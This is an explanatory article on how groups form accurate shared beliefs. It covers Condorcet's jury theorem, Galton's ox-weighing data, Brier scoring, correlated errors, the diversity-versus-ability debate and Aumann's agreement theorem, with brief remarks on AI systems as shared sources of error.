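# How groups form accurate shared beliefs, and what changes when AI systems join them

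## What is a shared belief, and when is it accurate?

A shared belief is one that every member of a group holds. For example, jurors may come to share a belief about a defendant's guilt, managers about next year's sales, and doctors about a patient's illness. Members usually start with some private information, which is evidence that only one of them has. The accuracy of their shared belief depends largely on whether that evidence reaches the rest of the group and whether the members' mistakes offset or reinforce each other.

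In a mixed group, some contributors are AI systems, mostly language models, which are programs that learn from text and can answer questions and converse. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) describes roles for them ranging from a tool that one member consults before answering to a participant that speaks in the discussion or votes.

### Origins of the study

The French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published the earliest formal result in 1785, about a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

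The best-known data come from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. In *Vox Populi*, the English statistician Francis Galton (1907) analysed 787 legible entry cards. He took the median estimate as the group's judgement, because a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He reported that the median was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to the worksheets and found small copying errors. The correct median was 1,208 pounds, and the ox's weight and the mean estimate were both 1,197.

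A reader in Cornwall objected that most entrants in such contests were butchers and farmers, so the result showed the judgement of experts, not the public. Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that about 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that some of the guesses were wild, but he admitted he had no facts to settle the question.

The journalist James Surowiecki opened his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the story of the same ox. The book's title became the usual name for the finding that a pooled judgement is often more accurate than most of the individual judgements in it. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that, in real economic forecasts, the crowd beat most of the individual economists about 70% of the time and all of them about 2% of the time. For simulated forecasters whose forecasts centred exactly on the truth, the figures were about 100% and 16%.

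### Four senses of what a group believes

Suppose three colleagues, Asha, Ben and Carla, need a machine part by Friday. Asha knows the supplier makes the part only at its northern plant. Ben knows the northern plant is closed until the following Monday. Carla knows the supplier has none left in stock. Any two of these facts leave a Friday delivery possible, but all three rule it out. Before they talk, each colleague writes down the probability that the part will arrive on time. Asha writes 95%, Ben 60% and Carla 85%.

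Their answers average 80%, a figure none of them holds. An average describes a set of answers, and it becomes a belief only if the members learn and adopt it. Galton's ox-weighing contest is an extreme case. The crowd's mean guess of 1,197 pounds was exactly right, and Wallis notes that the contest had only one winner.

The colleagues do share a belief, though a false one, because each of them thinks the part will probably arrive on time. They would share it even if none of them knew that the other two thought so.

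They also have distributed knowledge that the part will be late. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define distributed knowledge as what someone would know if they knew everything each member knows. Together, the three colleagues therefore have proof that the part will be late, although each of them believes it won't be.

Common knowledge requires much more. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that on Wednesday the supplier telephones each colleague separately and admits the delay. All three now know about it, but Asha may think she is the only one. If Ben then announces the delay at a meeting, everyone hears it and sees the others hear it, and the delay becomes common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives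 a similar example, in which students each know privately that their instructor will be late, and this becomes common knowledge when one of them says so aloud. Halpern and Moses count only truths as knowledge, so the false belief in a Friday delivery could never have become common knowledge, although the fact that all three colleagues held it could have.

Publicly announcing something that everyone already knows can change what people are able to work out. Halpern and Moses illustrate this with an old puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether anyone can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children answer no the first time. Each then reasons that if their own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen no mud and answered yes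 at once. Both therefore answer yes the second time. Both children had seen mud before their father spoke, but without the public announcement neither could ever have worked out that their own forehead was muddy. Telling each child privately, without the other noticing, would not have helped.

Halpern and Moses also distinguish two uses of communication. *Fact discovery* turns distributed knowledge into something at least one member explicitly knows. Carla would do this by asking her colleagues what they had heard about the supplier. *Fact publication* makes a fact common knowledge. A group can discover a fact without publishing it, as when one engineer works out the fault and tells nobody.

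Philosophers also use "group belief" in other ways. In *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, List distinguishes aggregate, common and corporate attitudes, and warns that conflating them causes confusion in the social sciences and in ordinary talk. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) describes Margaret Gilbert's account, in which a group believes something when it is common knowledge among the members that each has openly expressed a willingness to accept it jointly with the others. A committee could believe something in Gilbert's sense while its members privately doubt it, in which case its published position is poor evidence of a shared belief.

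### Combining answers and exchanging evidence

A group can pool what its members think in two ways. It can combine their answers with a rule such as an average or a majority vote. Each member's evidence then counts only through its effect on that member's answer. Or the members can discuss their evidence and reasons as well as their conclusions, and then each revise their own answer. Researchers call this kind of discussion deliberation.

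The two routes can give very different results. Averaging leaves Asha, Ben and Carla at 80%, and no weighting of their original answers could give less than 60%, the lowest of the three. If each of them mentions one fact, all three will see that the part cannot come on Friday. But exchanging facts works only if someone mentions the decisive ones, and groups often overlook what only one member knows. It also exposes members to social influence, a change in someone's judgement caused by learning what others think, whether or not the others have good grounds.

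Cui and Yasseri reserve "wisdom of crowds" for combining independent answers and "collective intelligence" for what groups achieve by interacting, though they acknowledge that the literature disagrees about the boundary. In the broader usage, collective intelligence is a group's ability to judge or solve problems well, whether or not its members interact.

### How researchers score accuracy

A shared belief can be accurate only if there is a fact for it to match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) makes it a condition of the whole approach that the correct answer does not depend on how the group decides. The question of whether a defendant committed a crime meets this condition, but the question of whether a committee chose the right logo may not.

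The accuracy of a numerical estimate is usually measured by its squared error, which is the square of the difference between the estimate and the true value. Galton's median of 1,208 pounds missed the ox's weight by 11 pounds, giving a squared error of 121. Doubling the miss to 22 pounds would quadruple the squared error to 484, so the measure penalises large misses heavily. The individual guesses had a correct mean and a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so their average squared error was roughly 3,800.

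Probabilities have to be scored differently, because a single event either happens or does not. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the standard method. In its usual modern form, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. The colleagues' average of 80% for a Friday delivery that never came scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If the part had arrived, the score would have been (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) sets out the original version, which adds the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives scores twice as large.

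Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. A forecaster who believes rain has a 70% chance and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21. Reporting 100% to look decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30.

Calibration is a narrower property than accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated when events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose a purchasing office gives each of 50 deliveries an 80% chance of arriving on time. If the office is well calibrated, about 40 will arrive on time. If only 30 do, the observed rate is 60%, and the office is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, whereas a Brier score can be calculated for a single forecast.

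Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Brier observed that the most useful forecasts are generally near 0 or 100%, and that to lower the score, a forecaster must make more of these forecasts and get them right.

### Bias, noise and independence

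Bias is error in a consistent direction, while noise is scatter that averages out. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams shooting at a target. A biased team's shots cluster in the wrong place, perhaps because the rifle's sight is bent, and a noisy team's shots land all around the bull's-eye.

A forecaster can also lack information, which is a different failing. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the differences with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters state the probability of two heads. The right answer for someone with no further information is 0.25. The last column gives the Brier score that each forecaster would average over many rounds.

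| Forecaster | Stated probability of two heads | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | always 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Has also seen the first toss | 0 after tails, 0.5 after heads | 0.125 |
| Biased: thinks heads comes up 60% of the time | always 0.36 | 0.200 |
| Noisy: sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0 or 0.5, regardless of the real tosses | 0.250 |

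The noisy forecaster does worse than the one who has seen nothing, even though the noisy forecasts average the correct 0.25. Noise also matters a good deal outside this example. Satopää and colleagues analysed four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Training, teamwork and the tracking of talented forecasters each improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was meant to remove bias.

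These components also help explain what the two routes to a group belief can achieve. Satopää, Salikhov et al. found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. More complex methods, such as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also reduced bias and drew more valid information from the forecasters. Averaging could not have solved the colleagues' problem with the supplier, because each of them lacked information.

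Noise averages out only to the extent that members' errors are independent, meaning that knowing one member's error does not help you predict another's. Members with independent errors may still give similar answers, since competent people all tend towards the truth. Error correlation measures how much members err in the same direction on the same questions, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones.

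People can make correlated errors even when they are kept apart. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may have heard the same lying witness, learned the same method or sat in the same overheated room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. If Asha, Ben and Carla had all relied on one outdated delivery schedule, their forecasts would have repeated the same mistake. Adding colleagues who had read the same schedule would not have helped, because the bias from shared information does not shrink as the crowd grows, according to *Neutral Pivoting* (2024).

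An AI system can be a shared source of this kind. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI-assisted forecasting as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult the same authoritative, always-available source. It treats the accuracy of language models and the correlation of their errors as separate quantities. This distinction matters because even a model that is rarely wrong can lead everyone who consults it to make the same mistake at the same time.

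### Agreement, confidence and accuracy

Agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, because nobody needs to know the right answer. Kahneman and colleagues compare this to looking at the back of a target, where the bullet holes are visible but the bull's-eye is not. An observer can see which teams shoot in tight clusters, but not whether a cluster is in the right place. In one study of asylum cases that US courts assigned to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, which is ample evidence of noise even if nobody can say what the correct rate was.

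The supplier example shows that a group can reach full agreement and barely become more accurate. Before any contact, the three colleagues' Brier scores are 0.90, 0.36 and 0.72, an average of 0.66. Suppose they then compare figures, mention no facts and all settle on 80%. They now agree, and each of them scores 0.64. Ben, who had been the least wrong, has gone from 0.36 to a considerably worse 0.64.

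Confidence does not guarantee accuracy either. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never met and took the more confident person's answer to each question. Even without discussion, this reproduced an earlier finding that two people who talk can outperform one. But people were more confident in answers that more people gave, whether or not those answers were correct. So when most people get a question wrong, choosing the more confident answer will tend to select a wrong one.

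Talking can also raise confidence. *Interaction with others increases decision confidence* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995) reports three studies and finds that people became more overconfident in their knowledge when they interacted with other decision makers. The results best fit the explanation that having to justify a choice to someone else makes people surer of it, even if they learn nothing new.

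## Why can many imperfect judgements combine into an accurate one?

Combining judgements can improve accuracy even when people don't talk to each other or learn anything new, because errors in different directions partly cancel. The remaining error depends on the number of people, how accurate each person is and how similar their mistakes are.

### Majority votes

If three voters choose between two options and each is independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single voter.

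Condorcet's jury theorem extends this to groups of any odd size. If voters are all equally likely to be right, do better than chance and make independent errors, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 100% as the group grows.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 73% | 98% | over 99.9% |
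| 51% of the time | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 40% of the time | 27% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the voters to repeated tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near 60%, which is a majority. The same reasoning explains the bottom row. If voters are right only 40% of the time, the share settles near 40%, so the majority in a large group is almost always wrong. Such a group would do better to let one randomly chosen member decide. When voters differ in accuracy, adding much weaker ones can lower the majority's accuracy unless their votes count for less.

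### Averages and Galton's ox

Errors in estimates of a quantity can cancel more directly than errors in votes, because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. In the Plymouth contest, half of the entries that Galton tabulated lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. One in twenty was below about 1,074 pounds, and one in twenty was above about 1,293 pounds. He thought the conditions favoured honest judgement because the sixpenny fee discouraged jokers, the prize encouraged effort, and no speeches swayed the entrants.

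Galton preferred the median to the mean because, as he wrote in a letter to *Nature*, an average gives "voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted by his biographer Karl Pearson in *Statistical Investigations*). A single guess of 10,000 pounds would have raised the mean by 11 pounds and barely moved the median. Galton suggested that juries use the median to set damages for the same reason.

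In the ox contest, the mean guess was more accurate than the median. The low guesses were further from the centre than the high ones, which pulled the mean down to the correct weight of 1,197 pounds, while the median was 1,208. Galton thought the guesses might have been spread unevenly because entrants used several different methods. Wallis points out that discarding the extreme guesses at both ends makes the mean less accurate, because it moves back towards the median. One contest is not enough to show which rule is better in general.

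If n people make unbiased estimates with unrelated errors, and each person's error has a standard deviation of s, the error of their mean has a standard deviation of s/√n. For the 787 entrants in Galton's ox-weighing contest, whose guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, that comes to 2.2 pounds. Under these assumptions, the mean would usually fall within a few pounds of the true weight, so the crowd needed only a little luck to get it exactly right.

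### The diversity prediction theorem

A simple identity connects the accuracy of an average to the spread of the answers in it. The social scientist Scott Page named it the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread of the answers

The spread is the average squared difference between each answer and the group's average. Each person's error has two parts: the difference between their answer and the group's average, and the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The products add up to zero across the group because the differences above the average balance those below it. The average squared error is therefore the spread plus the squared error of the average, and rearranging gives the identity.

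Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 140. Their errors are −20, 10 and 40, so their average squared error is (400 + 100 + 1,600)/3 = 700. Their mean guess is 110. The guesses are 30, 0 and 30 away from that mean, so the spread is (900 + 0 + 900)/3 = 600. The squared error of the mean is 10² = 100, which equals 700 − 600.

So the squared error of the group's average is never larger than the average of the members' squared errors. The group's average may still be no better than the best member's guess, as with the person who guessed 110, who did exactly as well as the group.

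The theorem is an arithmetic identity that holds for any set of numbers, including random ones, so it does not show that a group should seek out diversity, even though its name suggests this. Changing the answers to make them more diverse usually changes their average squared error too, so the identity alone cannot be used to predict the effect of more diversity. The table varies the guesses while the true value stays at 100.

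| Guesses | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 110, 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 140 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 80, 110, 170 | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 80, 110, 110 | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The second row has much more diversity than the first, but its average is no more accurate. The third row has the most diversity and the least accurate average. In the last row, a little diversity removes the average's error completely, because the one dissenter errs in the opposite direction from the others.

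### Correlated errors and shared bias

People who err together cancel less. Suppose n judges each have errors with variance s² (the square of the standard deviation), and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average adds up n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) shared terms of rs², then divides the total by n². The result is

variance of the average = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

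As more judges join, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second grows towards r. When r is positive, the variance therefore cannot fall below rs², however large the crowd.

A group's effective number of judges is the number of fully independent judges whose average would be as reliable as the group's. For n judges whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r, it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are as reliable as 2.7 independent ones. Adding ninety more raises the figure only to 3.26, and no group, however large, can exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

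| Error correlation | 10 judges count as | 100 judges count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Large crowds are especially sensitive to small correlations. If the errors of Galton's 787 entrants had been correlated at 0.01, the standard deviation of the error in their mean guess would have been 6.6 pounds instead of 2.2.

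Bias adds an error that averaging cannot remove. If every judge tends to be too high by b, the average also tends to be too high by b, and its expected squared error is b² plus the variance given above. If judges overestimate by 10 on average and their errors scatter with a standard deviation of 20, one judge has an expected squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging a hundred judges with unrelated scatter reduces this to 100 + 4 = 104, and averaging a million reduces it to almost exactly 100.

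From a single question, nobody can tell whether a group's shared error is a consistent bias or specific to that question. A group that always predicts deliveries two days too early can see the pattern in its record and add two days to future predictions. It can't correct shared errors this way if their direction varies unpredictably from one question to the next.

### Common causes and a repaired jury theorem

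Voters' judgements are rarely independent in practice, because even voters who never influence one another usually share evidence and surroundings. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) works out how these common causes affect Condorcet's theorem.

Condorcet's theorem, in its usual modern form, requires votes to be unrelated once the truth is known. In one of Dietrich and Spiekermann's examples, a jury violates this requirement because its members feel more lenient on sunny days. Even for someone who knows whether the defendant did it, one juror's vote for "innocent" is evidence that the sun is out, and so that the others will vote the same way. Dietrich and Spiekermann show that the requirement is guaranteed to hold when the truth is the only thing that influences more than one voter, but they regard that as a special case of little practical importance.

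Condorcet's theorem requires jurors to be independent and competent, meaning that each is more likely to be right than wrong, but it is hard to justify both assumptions for the same set of problems. Independence is plausible only for narrowly described problems, where all the common causes are held fixed. Among trials with the same evidence and the same weather, for example, the jurors' remaining errors should be unrelated. But in some of those trials the evidence will be thoroughly misleading, and the jurors will no longer be competent. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a team of doctors who rely on a pregnancy test that has given a rare false negative. Each doctor is then more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger team is more likely to reach the wrong majority verdict. Competence is plausible only on average over many different problems.

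Their repaired theorem divides problems into easy ones, on which each voter is right with some probability above one half, and hard ones, on which each voter is wrong with the same probability. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right on easy problems and almost certain to be wrong on hard ones. Its overall accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems that are easy.

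Suppose 80% of problems are easy and the rest are hard, and each voter has a 70% chance of being right on an easy problem but only 30% on a hard one. Each voter is then right 62% of the time overall. If voters' errors were independent, a majority vote among 9 people would be right 77% of the time, and among 101 people about 99%. Because voters tend to be wrong on the same hard problems, the figures are instead 74% and 80%, and voters beyond 101 barely improve accuracy.

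Larger groups still do better in this model, as long as easy problems outnumber hard ones. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend that condition by arguing that voters who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their answers. This argument works only if voters find out whether their past judgements were right.

The result also depends on how often voters are wrong on hard problems. Suppose they are right on 90% of easy problems, which make up 60% of the total, and on 45% of hard ones. A single voter is right 72% of the time, but the majority of a huge group is right only 60% of the time, because it gets every hard problem wrong. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) proves a more general theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The theorem rules out cases like this one by assuming that a given degree of competence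 is at least as common as the same degree of incompetence.

Deliberation and education matter in the more general theorem, whereas in Condorcet's version a large enough crowd is nearly infallible without them. Under the general theorem, a large group improves mainly by turning hard problems into easy ones, for instance by exposing a false witness. New members help most when they bring new evidence, as when every doctor runs a separate test.

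Direct copying can reduce a group's accuracy as much as shared evidence does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose everyone's own judgement, including the leader's, is right 60% of the time, and each follower copies the leader 20% of the time. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which happens 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. Because this is below half, the majority of a large enough crowd will almost always be wrong when the leader is. The crowd's accuracy falls from nearly 100% without copying to 60%, the same as the leader's.

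### Does diversity beat ability?

A different argument for diversity applies when groups also search for solutions. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page reported that a randomly selected team could beat a team of the best individual performers. They supported this with a computer simulation and a theorem. Page later wrote that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

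Hong and Page's simulation places 2,000 points on a circle and gives each one a random value. A problem solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, such as (12, 4, 13). This solver looks 12 places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then tries 4 places, then 13, and continues until none of its steps leads to an improvement. In a team, each solver starts from the best point found so far. Hong and Page compared a team of the ten best of the 6,840 possible solvers with a team of ten random ones, and the random team found higher values. Their explanation was that the best solvers resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places.

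The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both parts of the argument. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that whenever one gets stuck another can find an improvement, and that identical copies of a solver do no better than one. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson illustrates the consequences with six solvers and a die that selects among them. A team chosen by fifty rolls almost certainly includes all six solvers, and a team with all six always finds the highest point. Ten thousand rolls produce well over fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of it and sometimes get stuck. The theorem shows only that the first team beats the second, which doesn't help an employer, who can't hire multiple copies of the same applicant.

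Thompson also showed that the theorem as published can fail when two points have equal values. Requiring all the values to differ repairs the proof, but Thompson argues that the repaired theorem does little more than restate its assumptions.

The simulation is harder to dismiss. Thompson reproduced its result but attributed it to randomness, which is well known to help search algorithms, rather than to diversity. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two solvers by how many positions in their lists differed. Thompson's teams with the highest possible diversity score did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

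One reply is that this diversity score depends on the order of a solver's steps, when the variety of steps across the team matters more. The score treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both solvers try the same three steps. A team gets stuck only where none of its steps leads to an improvement, whatever their order. In the two teams that Thompson lists, the ten best solvers have only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while the ten random solvers have 19. A team with just 10 step lengths could still get the maximum diversity score. Thompson's test therefore does not rule out Hong and Page's explanation of the simulation, though the criticism of the theorem stands.

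The simulation's result may not hold in other settings. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists conditions under which random teams are more varied than expert ones, including a very uneven landscape and many possible search methods. In simulations on smoother landscapes, where neighbouring points have similar values, teams of the best performers can outperform random teams. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* describes a replication of Hong and Page's models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

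The simulation also lets every solver see the true value of each point they try, which groups forming beliefs usually cannot do. A team fixing software can similarly run the program and keep whatever works, but someone guessing the weight of an ox cannot tell which of two guesses is closer. In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the gains in problem solving to tools achieving more together than separately, which is different from errors cancelling in an average. Yet research on actual groups gives the slogan less support in problem solving. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity mattered more than individual ability when groups estimated quantities, but ability tended to matter more when they solved difficult technical or mathematical problems.

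## If people honestly share their opinions, will they agree on the truth?

People can treat each other's opinions as evidence. If a colleague expects a delivery to be late, she may know something about the supplier that you don't. Theorists have studied two kinds of people who learn this way: ideal reasoners, who work out what evidence could have led to an opinion, and people who average the opinions they hear.

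### Aumann's agreement theorem

Theorists call ideal reasoners Bayesians. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every way the world might be, and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. The updated probability is called the posterior.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the two have quite different evidence.

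To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge between Asha and Ben that Asha gives some event a probability of 70%. Then there is a set of possible situations that they commonly know to include the real one, and in every one of them Asha's evidence would lead her to 70%. The event's probability across the whole set is therefore also 70%. If Ben's probability is common knowledge too, then by the same argument it equals the probability across the set. Because they share a prior, they calculate the same probability for the set, so their own probabilities must match.

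Aumann gives the example of two people with a coin that may be biased, who both start by treating every degree of bias as equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. Someone who sees heads thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of heads, and someone who sees tails thinks the chance is 1/3. If one sees heads and the other sees tails, and they exchange these estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both revise to 1/2. If both had seen heads, both would have said 2/3 and then revised to 3/4, because they are combining their evidence rather than averaging their estimates.

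Another of Aumann's examples, recast here with cards, shows that two people can know each other's opinions and still disagree. A dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and asks how likely it is to be the 1 or the 4. Asha learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is in fact the 1, so Asha answers 1/2 and Ben answers 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, because Ben would say 1/3 for either low card and Asha would say 1/2 for any card. But Ben can't tell whether Asha knows his answer. As far as he knows, the card could be the 3, and then she would not know whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

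### How repeated announcements lead to agreement

Suppose Ben now announces 1/3. Asha learns nothing new about the card, but it becomes common knowledge that the card is not the 4. If it were the 3, Asha would now know that and answer 0. Instead she says 1/2 again, so Ben rules out the 3 and revises his answer to 1/2. As with the muddy children, someone who repeats an old answer can convey new information.

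Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two Bayesians with a common prior and finitely many possible pieces of evidence will eventually agree if they take turns announcing their updated opinions. Each announcement lets the listener rule out every situation in which the speaker would have said something else. There are finitely many situations, so the announcements eventually stop ruling any out. At that point the opinions are common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

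Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational people can repeat the same conflicting opinions for any number of rounds, then suddenly agree in the last one. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues* (2023), showed that almost any finite sequence of stated probabilities could be the start of a rational conversation. In one example, two people take turns saying 1/4, four times in all, and then both say 3/4. An outsider with only the transcript therefore can't tell whether two people are being stubborn or reasonable. The one exception is when someone announces 0% or 100%, because a rational listener who trusts the speaker's reasoning must then agree at once.

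When Bayesians share opinions, each asks what the other must have seen to hold that opinion. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong contrasts this with haggling, in which one person bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they settle somewhere in between.

### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

People who honestly share their opinions can agree without finding the truth. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin in private and are asked how likely the coins are to differ, both will say 50%, because each has seen only their own coin. They agree immediately, but neither learns anything from the other's answer. If they told each other how their coins landed, they would know for certain whether the coins differ. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, call this kind of agreement a false consensus.

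Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis described such cases as rare, because they depend on exact coincidences. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time. Asha will then put the chance that the coins differ at 49% if she has seen heads and 51% if she has seen tails. Her answer reveals her coin, so Ben can work out whether the two differ. But she has to report her opinion precisely. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she says 50% either way and the false consensus returns. People who choose in sequence and see only each other's choices can get stuck for a similar reason.

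Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, identified a condition that rules out false consensus. Two people's evidence consists of *substitutes* if each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The coins are *complements*, the opposite case. Learning one coin alone does not reduce the expected squared error, but learning it when you already know the other reduces the error by 1/4. The three facts about the supplier were also complements, because they ruled out a Friday delivery only when combined. Frongillo and colleagues proved that if the evidence consists of substitutes, and still does whatever the two people have already revealed, then people who nearly agree are also nearly accurate. "Accurate" here means close to what the two would believe if they shared all their evidence, though that evidence could itself be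 misleading.

Kong and Schoenebeck proved a similar result for any number of people whose private information is independent once the outcome is known. For example, two doctors might run separate tests whose errors are unrelated. When such people nearly agree, each person's undisclosed evidence would add little, and the whole group's would add at most the sum of these small amounts. Condorcet's theorem requires the same independence of votes, and common causes can violate it in both cases.

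Even when exchanging opinions doesn't produce a false consensus, it can be a poor substitute for exchanging evidence. The LessWrong review describes a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, with heads and tails equally likely to be the favoured side. Someone tosses it twice, and two people each see one of the tosses, chosen separately at random. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When they tell each other this, they become about 94% confident, because they may have seen different tosses. If they also said which toss they saw, they would know whether to stay at 90% because they saw the same toss or rise to about 99% because they saw different ones.

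*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines people who tell each other which action they expect to be best, instead of stating probabilities. It replaces the substitutes condition with the weaker assumption that the problem can be solved with little communication. The guaranteed value of the action they agree on falls exponentially with the amount of communication the problem needs.

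### How much conversation agreement takes

Two experts might need years to tell each other everything they know, but *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) showed that they can approximately agree with far less communication. If two Bayesians with a common prior take turns announcing their opinions, they will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages, no matter how much they know. Coming within 25 percentage points with a probability of 75% takes at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²) = 64 messages. Coming within 10 points with a probability of 90% takes at most 1,000.

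Large disagreements cannot persist without moving someone's opinion. While two people remain more than ε apart, each message tends to shift the listener's opinion by about ε, in a direction nobody can predict. An opinion that wanders between 0 and 1 in steps of ε usually reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps, where it can move no further. The messages need not be precise. Aaronson proved a bound of the same form, though with a much larger constant, for people who say only whether their opinion is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary observer who has heard the conversation but has no private information.

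A small gap in percentage points can matter a lot. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two people who estimate the probability of a catastrophe as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 billion. Their estimates are close when measured by squared error, but most people would call this a serious disagreement. Frongillo and colleagues extended Aaronson's result to other measures, including one by which these estimates are far apart.

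Real arguments don't look much like these conversations. Aaronson imagines that Bob gives a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it's 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her reply to move Bob to 90% on average, perhaps to 85% or 95% depending on what else he knows. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues in *We Can't Foresee to Disagree* that such reasoners can't publicly predict whether the other's next estimate will be higher or lower than their own. He also doubts that conversations often reach the point Aumann's theorem requires, where everyone is sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking.

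### Do people share a prior?

People without a common prior can share all their evidence and still disagree. Suppose Asha initially gives a claim a 50% chance and Ben gives it 20%. Both then see the same evidence, which is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Asha moves to 75% and Ben to 43%, and neither has any more evidence to share.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann observed that the agreement theorem might count as evidence against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. But they might disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning, so Aumann did not think the evidence was conclusive.

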